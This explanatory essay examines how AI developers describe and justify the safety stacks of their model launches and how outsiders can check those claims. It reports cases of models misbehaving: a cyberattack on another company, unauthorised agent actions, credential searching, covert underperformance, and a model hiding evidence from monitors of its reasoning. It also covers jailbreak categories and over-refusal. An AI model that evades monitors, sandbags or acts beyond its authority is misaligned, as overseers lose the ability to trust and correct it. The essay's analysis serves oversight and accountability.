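# Safety claims at AI model launches: why developers publish them and how they can be checked

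## What a safety stack is and what developers claim about it

A safety stack is the set of protections around an AI model once customers can use it. It includes the training that teaches the model to decline certain requests, the smaller programs that screen requests and answers, the rules on who may have an account, the monitoring of past conversations, and the action a company takes when it finds abuse. The term appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for deciding which protections a powerful model needs. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses an older name for the same idea, "defense in depth." Each protection has gaps, and the developer relies on the others to cover them.

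The protections exist because the most capable models have skills that developers call dual-use, meaning they can serve good or bad ends. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. A model that can troubleshoot virology experiments might speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI testing organisation METR, counts twelve companies with published policies on how they evaluate models for severe risks and which safeguards they apply. When one of these companies releases a stronger model, it usually announces stronger protections on the same day.

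### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a model to search the code of a widely used server program for security flaws and write a working exploit for one of them. A defender might ask for this to prove to a colleague that the flaw is real, but an attacker who wants to break into servers might type exactly the same words.

The first layer concerns the account. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names: Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply to use. Mythos is an example of trusted access, which means looser restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Developers can also tighten restrictions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*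 (2026), the company makes its model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Account checks can distinguish a known security firm from an anonymous stranger, but they cannot identify who is using the firm's account after its password is stolen, and they provide little information about a new customer with no history.

The next layer is the input classifier. A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Checking every message carefully would take a lot of computing power, so developers tend to run a simple check first and a more demanding one second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the June 2026 predecessor of Fable 5.2, describes these two stages. A probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes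 text. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Fable 5 would probably block the request for an exploit at this stage, since Anthropic designed the blocks to cover dual-use work. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would then usually answer instead.

A classifier is good at catching requests that resemble its training examples, but it can miss an oddly worded request or a harmful task split into harmless-looking pieces. Developers compensate with a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they deliberately block so that fewer harmful ones get through. This causes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a low error rate affects many people.

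If the request gets past the classifier, the main model may still decline it, because developers also train the model itself to refuse. The word "refusal" covers both a model declining a request and a classifier blocking one. Training the model to refuse is useful because the model can use the whole conversation and answer the safe part of a question. OpenAI trains its model to refuse biological misuse separately from its classifiers, so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same prompt. But the same model is also trained to follow the user's instructions, so a clever prompt can get it to comply.

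An output classifier then checks the answer as the model produces it. In OpenAI's version, classifiers monitor the model's activations for signs that harmful text is coming. If they find any, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check decides whether to block it. This layer can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-sounding question, which no input check could. But it may act late. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a set of software-exploitation tasks, the model's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns (steps in the model's work). The benchmark measures skill at exploitation, and nobody tries to disguise the tasks.

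Some abuse is visible only across many conversations, so developers keep records and search them afterwards. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable class of models, including traffic from business customers, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to human reviewers. Later monitoring can connect requests that each looked harmless alone, but only after the user has received the answers.

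The last part of the stack is the response to flagged activity. OpenAI lists several steps short of a ban: extra monitoring, a stricter blocking setting, a prompt to apply for trusted access, and the loss of access to the model's advanced biology or cybersecurity abilities. The company also admits that acting against whole accounts is imprecise, since its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. A ban does not take back information the model has already provided, and it may not stop a determined person from opening another account.

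This order simplifies the real systems, in which a single classifier may cover both request and answer. The layers also differ in importance. A safeguard is load-bearing if the developer could not say that the release is acceptably safe without it. The cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 are clearly load-bearing. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 *because* the classifiers fired consistently in its capability tests, and it could no longer draw that conclusion if they stopped firing.

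### Jailbreaks, red-teaming and hardening

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its protections. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, where the content is probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of prohibited requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has found one does not need to find another for each new task.

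Anthropic and OpenAI both aim to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, but neither promises that none exist. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model built with current methods.

Red-teaming means testing protections by trying to defeat them. The attackers may be employees, hired specialists, government institutes, or outside researchers who earn a reward for each flaw they report, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. OpenAI also uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to generate far more attacks on its models than human testers could. Some testers get more information than an ordinary customer would. OpenAI told four private red-teaming firms which stage of the stack had blocked each attempt, so that they could probe weak points systematically.

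Developers then use the results to make the stack harder to get past. They may train the model on successful attacks, retrain a classifier on new examples, or widen the safety margin. Better training can improve a system's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas a wider margin blocks more of both. Either can produce a better score on a test made up only of attacks. OpenAI notes that some of the higher jailbreak-resistance scores for GPT-6 Luna, its smallest model of that generation, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A company that announces it has "strengthened its safeguards" may have made any of these changes.

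### Three different things called safety

Launch announcements often list different kinds of safety claims together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra has seven numbered points, including resistance to jailbreaks, better alignment, and resistance to prompt injection. All three concern harm that a model might do, but the harm has a different source in each case.

With misuse, it starts with the user, who wants something dangerous and tries to get it. The layers described above mostly address this case.

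In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or document that the model reads on the user's behalf, and the model follows them, perhaps by sending private files to a stranger. (OpenAI also uses the term for attempts by users to override a developer's instructions, but here it refers only to hidden instructions from someone else.) A classifier trained to recognise requests for cyberattacks may be of little use against prompt injection, because an instruction such as "forward this invoice to the following address" does not look like a cyberattack.

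In the remaining case, there is no attacker, and the model itself does something no one authorised, such as deleting data, working around a restriction that blocks its task, or reporting that it tested code when it did not. Developers discuss this as a matter of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days before that model's launch, treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to serious harm, each with its own safeguards. The company runs a monitor for the model's own actions, which examines its reasoning and behaviour while it works and can halt a task. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss things and that damage can occur before it halts the task.

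A model can get better in one of these respects and worse in another. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Whether Mythos 5.1 was "safer" depends on which behavior is meant, and can't be determined from a single score.

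### Where the claims appear

Most people see safety claims in the launch post, a web page that announces the model and is partly an advertisement. Anthropic's post for Fable 5 covers prices, benchmark results and a game of Pokémon alongside the new safeguards. It also includes limits and caveats, some of them in footnotes and captions. One chart shows Fable 5 making no progress on cyberattack tasks. According to its caption, the tests involved no attempts to evade the safeguards.

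The system card is the longer technical document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and protections. The one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages, with separate chapters on cybersecurity, harmful requests, the model's safety when it uses tools (including prompt injection) and alignment. It also records whether the safeguards were on or off for each test, which changes what the result means. Tests with the safeguards off measure what the model can do, while tests with them on measure what the public can get from it.

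A system card may summarize a separate, internal safeguards report. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of its GPT-6 Astra system card as a public summary of such a report, which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI's leadership drew on the internal report when it judged the protections sufficient for launch. Outsiders see that conclusion but only part of the evidence for it.

Business customers can also consult a company's trust page, which collects its security and compliance documents. Anthropic, for example, briefly explains two tiers of cyberattack risk in its system card and keeps the compliance framework they come from on its trust site. An October 2025 overview by OpenAI lists other sources, such as a hub for evaluation results, reports on enforcement actions, and threat-intelligence reports about misuse.

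Developers revise these documents after release. Sixteen days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected its summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda and updates next to the original cards. Developers also change the protections themselves. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier after launch to block far fewer harmless requests, so figures from launch day describe a system no longer in use.

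### How to take a claim apart

A complete safety claim has six parts: what the developer protects, against whom, by what measure, compared with what, tested by whom, and on which version. The invented claim "our new model blocks 99% of attacks" omits who the attackers are, what the result is compared with, who ran the test, and which version was tested.

1. What is protected? "Our new model" could mean the model alone or the whole stack, and "attacks" could mean requests for bioweapons, hidden instructions in e-mails, or a single known trick. When Anthropic reported a block rate of over 99% in June 2026, the figure covered one specific technique that Amazon researchers had found.

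2. Against whom? The attacker might be a curious teenager who types a plain request, or a well-paid team with months to spend. A figure for the teenager says almost nothing about the team.

3. By what measure? The 99% could be a share of prompts, of conversations or of attackers, and attackers can try again. On prompt injection, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of queries in an internal test, but also an estimated 8.5% attack success rate over 15 attempts per scenario on a set of attacks from Gray Swan, a security-testing company. The sentence is also silent on harmless requests. A system that refused everything would block 100% of attacks.

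4. Compared with what? The previous model may have blocked 98%, or 50%. Even a stated comparison needs care. OpenAI set a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra beside 59% for its predecessor, on prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier models, so a poor score for the predecessor was to be expected.

5. Tested by whom? The developer's own staff, a contractor or a government body may have done the work, with very different amounts of time and access. For Fable 5, an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, while the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. The most demanding option is a frontier AI audit, in which an independent body verifies a developer's safety and security claims with access to non-public information.

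6. On which version? The model, its classifiers and its settings may all have changed since the test. Coverage can vary between products on the same day, too. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions does not run on one of the interfaces through which programmers can reach Astra.

With the gaps filled, the invented sentence might read: "With its classifiers on, the version we released on 1 June refused 990 of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks; an outside firm sent each request once, using publicly known jailbreaks, and last year's model refused 900." This claim is narrower, but another firm could repeat the test, and a buyer could see that it did not cover persistent attackers, requests about biology or whether the classifiers block harmless work.

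## Why developers say they publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish hundreds of pages on their safeguards, even though such complete claims take work to produce and give rivals, reporters and opposing lawyers something to quote. They give five main reasons: they can now release a dangerous capability only with strong protections, their own policies call for a written assessment, users need to know what the system will block, governments and partners need the same facts, and other developers can copy what works. They talk less about sales, lawsuits and investors as reasons.

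### Protections as a condition of release

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an early and unusually full statement of the first reason. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a tier in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The tier applies once Anthropic can no longer rule out that a model would significantly help people with a basic science background obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy then requires protections that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic argues in the report that it has met this requirement.

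Anthropic expects that an amateur attacker would need guidance over weeks or months, across dozens of exchanges, so a trick that yields one answer would be of limited use. The attacker would need a universal jailbreak that keeps the model's answers accurate and detailed. If such jailbreaks take a long time to find and Anthropic blocks them quickly, few attackers will have a working one for long enough to get the guidance they need.

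Anthropic supported the first half of this with a public challenge. Of 339 people who got past its classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. For the second half, it retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying one could take days. Anthropic concluded that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

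That conclusion is an estimate, and Anthropic gave several reasons for caution. The challenge tested earlier classifiers, and the deployed ones might be easier to beat because they were smaller and were meant to block fewer harmless requests. Protection was also weaker against anyone who needs only a little help. The policy's wording allowed stricter readings, too. Anthropic chose to put "significant obstacles" in front of the most likely routes to harm, and explained why it did not try to close every route. The company wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had passed, but outsiders can see and dispute each step, which is hard to do with a one-line announcement.

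When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said it was releasing the model with its "strongest set of safeguards to date," according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards*. OpenAI had made real changes, including tighter limits on sensitive cybersecurity requests and on repeated misuse. But "strongest to date" is a comparison with OpenAI's older safeguards, and the new model was also more capable than the older ones, so its safeguards could be stronger and still not keep up with its capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI later wrote that it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. If so, it could have called them its "strongest to date" every time.

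OpenAI used the same reasoning to explain a delay with its next major model, Astra. In July 2026, other models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra was not involved, but on 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached "Critical," the highest cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework. A Critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

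Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also estimated that its new internal monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It judged Astra's protections sufficient on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the public warning. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

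On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reported a similar condition on an earlier stage, training, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models would require better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The extra time was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files an attacker would need to steal to copy it. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

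A delay like this is better evidence than any successful launch that a company's standards are real, because outsiders learn very little from a test that every model passes. It also has a commercial cost. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the standard he describes applies to training, so the delay is only indirect evidence of what Anthropic requires before a release.

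### Policies, users, governments and rivals

The ASL-3 report also illustrates the second reason, since Anthropic wrote it to meet an obligation in its own policy. In an appendix, Anthropic lists the evidence for each of the policy's criteria. It notes that the details for the threat modelling criterion are internal only, and that the documentation for the criterion on models that run on other companies' platforms exists but is confidential. Anthropic therefore decides how much of the detail outsiders see, even when its policy requires an assessment.

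A policy published in advance can still make it harder for a company to stay silent about a result. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the thresholds. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it announced this the next day. Without a public threshold, it could more easily have treated the result as one more benchmark score. But a company can rewrite its own rules, which weakens this reason. A timeline by The Next Web lists a weakened safety pledge among Anthropic's actions in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI has said it will revise its framework too. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require some reporting regardless of company policy.

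The case for telling users what will be blocked is more practical. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its extra checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, a user might have to review the paused action before continuing. Elsewhere, such as in the programming interface (API), the task would stop. OpenAI also admitted that the safeguards would disrupt work more at launch than it ultimately intended. With this warning, a firm that wants to leave Astra working on its code overnight can plan for interruptions.

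Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows that users want this information and that developers do not always volunteer it. The company had been quietly downgrading certain requests to its most capable model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, two days after the model's release, the company responded to criticism by agreeing to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request. This is stronger evidence that disclosure is needed than that concern for users drove it.

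Governments and testing partners need information because some of them have to handle the model themselves. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra, and would recommend security controls to outside firms running the riskier tests. It said it was announcing the result to be transparent with the public and "the safety and security communities". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay the release. So the US government had a private channel and did not need the blog post. The public warning was more useful to people without such a channel, such as volunteer software maintainers and security teams at ordinary companies, who might soon have to deal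 with flaws that models like Astra find.

Developers also need common terms for the facts they share. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. Without such a system, one company may report a jailbreak as "severe" while another reports much the same jailbreak as "narrow".

The last reason is to encourage other companies to adopt safer practices, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top." When a company publishes a safety technique, others can adopt it, and when it becomes known for a responsible practice, it attracts staff whom its rivals also want. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

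This testimony comes from someone well placed to know, but he refers to the practice only as "X" and names no company that changed its behaviour. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but sees a problem with the signal, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise X whether or not it was the deciding factor.

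The technical record is also inconclusive about whether developers copy each other's published safety methods. Anthropic published its classifier method in 2025, and classifiers are now standard at OpenAI too. The three leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all reserve their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users, but Futurum Group's analyst note *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes them as having reached that policy independently. Companies facing the same problem may arrive at the same answer without copying. Publishing a method so that rivals can adopt it also conflicts with the need for secrecy, because rivals cannot copy details that a developer withholds from attackers.

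### The Astra safety overview, point by point

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra is a good example because it is short and can be checked against the much longer system card. Only one of its seven points reports a numerical result. Most of the others compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in words such as "significantly more robust." The table pairs each point with a relevant result from the system card.

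| Point | What the overview offers | A relevant result in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, with stronger protections | A description, without figures | Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges in an outside lab's test; Sol solved 34 |
| 2. Better resistance to jailbreaks | A comparison in words | Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk biology jailbreak prompts; Sol refused 5.8% |
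| 3. Better alignment | A comparison with a figure: roughly half as many serious flags in more than 54,000 tasks | 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol |
| 4. Monitoring for unauthorised actions | A description; the cost is "significant" | The monitor cannot automatically pause some conversations on the programming interface |
| 5. Lower monitorability | Bad news, without figures | Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time; Sol did so 16.1% of the time |
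| 6. Safer browsing and office work | A comparison in words | Harmful outcomes in 3.0% of adversarial workplace tests with default instructions, against 8.0% for Sol |
| 7. Safer answers in high-risk conversations, with fewer needless refusals | A comparison in words | A slightly worse score for avoiding refusal of harmless biology requests: 0.978, against 0.989 for Sol |

The one figure is supported by the data, within limits. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model continue them with simulated tools, and used an automated monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking. Astra's rate was 0.063% and Sol's was 0.135%. Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This could have made Astra behave better, but in tasks where neither model showed such suspicion, the gap was slightly larger,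 at about 57% fewer flags. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI also cautions that the result is more informative about use inside the company than about use by customers.

OpenAI also left a favorable result out of the overview, an improvement from 5.8% to 97.3% on jailbreaks. It had good reason to do so because, as with the cybersecurity figures, the prompts were written to defeat earlier models, and the test left out the classifiers that protect Astra in use.

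The workplace result shows the same pattern, but less strongly. Harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra without the instructions that tell the model when to ask for permission, and from 8.0% to 3.0% with them. Users get those instructions by default, so customers will see the smaller improvement.

The overview leaves out a qualification to point 7. OpenAI writes that Astra achieves a "Pareto improvement," meaning that it handles unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones. That may be true of the general tests behind the claim, but OpenAI reports a slight increase in over-refusal in biology. The nonprofit SecureBio found the same pattern when it tested a version with safeguards. Astra refused more of the requests it should refuse, but allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99% for Sol.

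The most serious bad news is in point 5. The overview says plainly that Astra is more likely than Sol to leave evidence of misbehaviour out of its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model like Astra writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's monitors work less well if that evidence is missing.

The system card makes the problem look larger. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions and avoid detection. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it underperformed covertly.

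The overview softens this by saying that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. But the card also reports that in tests without such instructions, Astra's reasoning still gave monitors less useful information at most reasoning lengths. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack, which is why OpenAI uses that kind. OpenAI released Astra partly on the grounds that the model breaks restrictions less often.

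The overview is accurate on most points and includes the worst finding. But readers have to open the card to learn how large any of the changes are, or that one of the improvements has an exception.

### Sales, lawsuits and investors

Developers rarely give commercial reasons for publishing safety documents, but those reasons are easy to find in the surrounding material. In the Filipino edition of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI introduces the model as the most intelligent and most aligned in the world, presenting alignment as a selling point alongside intelligence.

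Large customers have particular reasons to care about safety claims. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in its own products, it held back the version that other companies build into their software. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI was meanwhile working with partners and customers on safety and security requirements for use at scale. With Astra, OpenAI let business customers receive alerts when its monitor flags that the model may have acted without authority, so that their own security teams can investigate. Customers can only plan for such alerts if the developer explains what the monitor covers, so publishing that information is part of selling the product.

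Liability creates a less visible incentive to publish. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that compliance with AI laws should not protect them. Under such a rule, a dated record of tests, known limits and repairs could help a company show that it had been careful. But if Astra deliberately underperformed in a way that later hurt someone, a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly quote OpenAI's admission that it might not catch this. The incentive is therefore mixed, and a company thinking only about lawsuits might prefer careful, heavily qualified documents to boasting or publishing nothing. Amodei does not state this motive; it is an inference from how negligence works.

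Investors are another audience for safety claims. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called on leading laboratories to slow down or pause frontier development. Days earlier, it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). A company that lists its shares in the United States must tell investors about material risks, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. It therefore has a reason to keep its public safety claims consistent with what it tells investors. The timing of Anthropic's call invites suspicion, but the share sale cannot fully explain the practice of publishing safety claims, since Anthropic had published its ASL-3 report a year earlier.

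### What bad news says about motive

Astra's lower monitorability is one of several unfavourable results that developers published in the second half of 2026. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 1 September, it said it had paused some training and cybersecurity tests after its agents took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had already disclosed its own pause.

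These disclosures draw criticism. The day after Astra's launch, Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, called the combination of better alignment and less visible reasoning an "uncomfortable tradeoff," under a headline that described the model as controversial. A company interested only in good publicity would have left the monitorability results out of its overview, or at least put them further down. The disclosures are good evidence that people inside these companies can get a damaging finding published.

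The disclosures are weaker evidence of why the company allows them. It may want to be honest, expect the news to come out anyway, or hope that admitting one problem will make its other claims more believable. A disclosure is stronger evidence of honesty when the company could have hidden the problem. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face attack for long, because the victim was another company. The monitorability results would have been easier to hide, since most of them depend on raw reasoning that ordinary customers never see. But the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Astra and also found that it had become much better at controlling its reasoning, so OpenAI was not the only one that knew.

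A series of admissions also doesn't reveal how many findings developers kept internal. OpenAI withholds details that might help attackers, and Anthropic withholds proprietary information and preliminary analyses as well. Those are reasonable grounds for redaction, but a developer could also use them to withhold a finding that was merely embarrassing, and readers of the public version would have no way to tell.

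## Why critics discount the claims

Even a reader who trusts a developer's motives can doubt its claims. Critics make five objections: developers evaluate their own models, they leave out what a reader would need to test a claim, their warnings also serve as advertising, they can present a more capable model as a safer one, and the protections they describe may not cover the models they use internally. Publishing more would answer most of the complaints about omissions and capability presented as safety. It would do less about self-evaluation, advertising and internal use, because even a thorough document comes from the company that built the model, wrote the standard and profits from the sale.

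### Developers grade their own work

A developer assessing a new model chooses the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether the results cross it. It can also revise the threshold before the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the company's recent policy changes, which include new thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. The report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which covers the Claude family of models.

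Developers can tighten or loosen their safety rules when they revise them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes a revision that loosened one. Shortly before Anthropic had to meet a new standard for protecting its model weights, it dropped the requirement to protect them against insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process them. The blog's author presumes that Anthropic could not meet the old version, which is a guess, though the timing supports it. The exclusion is also wider than it looks, because an outsider who hacks one of those insiders may get the same access.

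Self-grading is hardest to check when no stated number decides the result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's threshold decisions as ultimately a matter of "vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks most such judgments turn out well, but he wants to know what higher number would have changed the answer. He rejects Anthropic's conclusion on one of its autonomy thresholds, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by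 a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3.

Developers can reply that they already let outsiders test their models, and that this sometimes changes the product. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such case. OpenAI gave the nonprofit several versions of its November model, including one with no biology safeguards. An early version with only the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a backup layer, but the outside testing led to a better backup for customers.

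OpenAI controlled what SecureBio could test and decided what to do about the results. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. Developers could partly address this objection by publishing, before they run the tests, which results would trigger a threshold. Outsiders could then check whether a developer had judged its results correctly. They could not overrule the developer, which is the main argument for an independent audit.

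### What the documents leave out

The AI Lab Watch post also compared what four developers had disclosed by August 2025. Each had recently begun to say that its most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. They had previously argued that their models were safe because the models lacked such capabilities. Now they had to show that their protections worked against both misuse through their own services and theft of the weights, since a thief can run a model with its safeguards disabled.

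| Developer and models | Protections against misuse | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | A reasonable outline of its classifiers, with decent evidence that they are robust | Claims protection against organised criminals and corporate spies, but excludes many insiders |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | A reasonable outline and decent evidence, though less than Anthropic's | Claims to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk; names no type of attacker |
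| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Almost no information; does not specify that classifiers block harmful answers | Claims a level called SL2, which is credible but probably too low to stop criminals |
| xAI: Grok 4 | Mentions "filters" without explaining what they are or how well they work | Claims to stop motivated thieves other than states; offers no support |

These are one blogger's judgments, but the xAI case shows why the missing details matter. The company reported that, even without its filters, Grok 4 answered none of the harmful requests in a test, and 1% of them with a jailbreak. But the model did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent. The blogger allows that both could be true, since xAI may have meant its safeguards to be narrow, but nobody outside the company can tell without a definition of "harmful."

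Anthropic and OpenAI have since filled some of the gaps. In 2025, Anthropic's policy on misaligned models promised little more than a written safety case once its AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The company's August 2026 report contains a long argument about misalignment, divided into eight claims, with sections on the argument's limitations and the company's redactions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on biological and chemical threat modelling, safeguards and internal use, as well as a change log. The security of the weights is still difficult to judge from launch material. OpenAI's overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the model), but not the kind of thief these measures should stop.

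The findings on Google DeepMind and xAI apply to their 2025 models. Even then, the need for secrecy was a weak justification for those omissions. A developer may have good reason to hide a classifier's exact weaknesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published what their classifiers do and how they tested them. Google DeepMind and xAI could have done the same at little risk.

Longer documents are also harder for new readers to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that much of the material in a system card has to be there in case something goes wrong, but looks exactly as one would expect, so he tries to skip it. He has read many of these cards, but a hospital IT manager reading one for the first time would have trouble knowing which parts to skip.

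### Warnings as advertising

When a company says its model is too dangerous for ordinary release, it is also saying that the model is very powerful. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this point about Anthropic, which had restricted Claude Mythos to selected organisations while warning of its cybersecurity capabilities. He told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that this was "clearly incredible marketing," and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) also reports that he suggested some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in few hands. He said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

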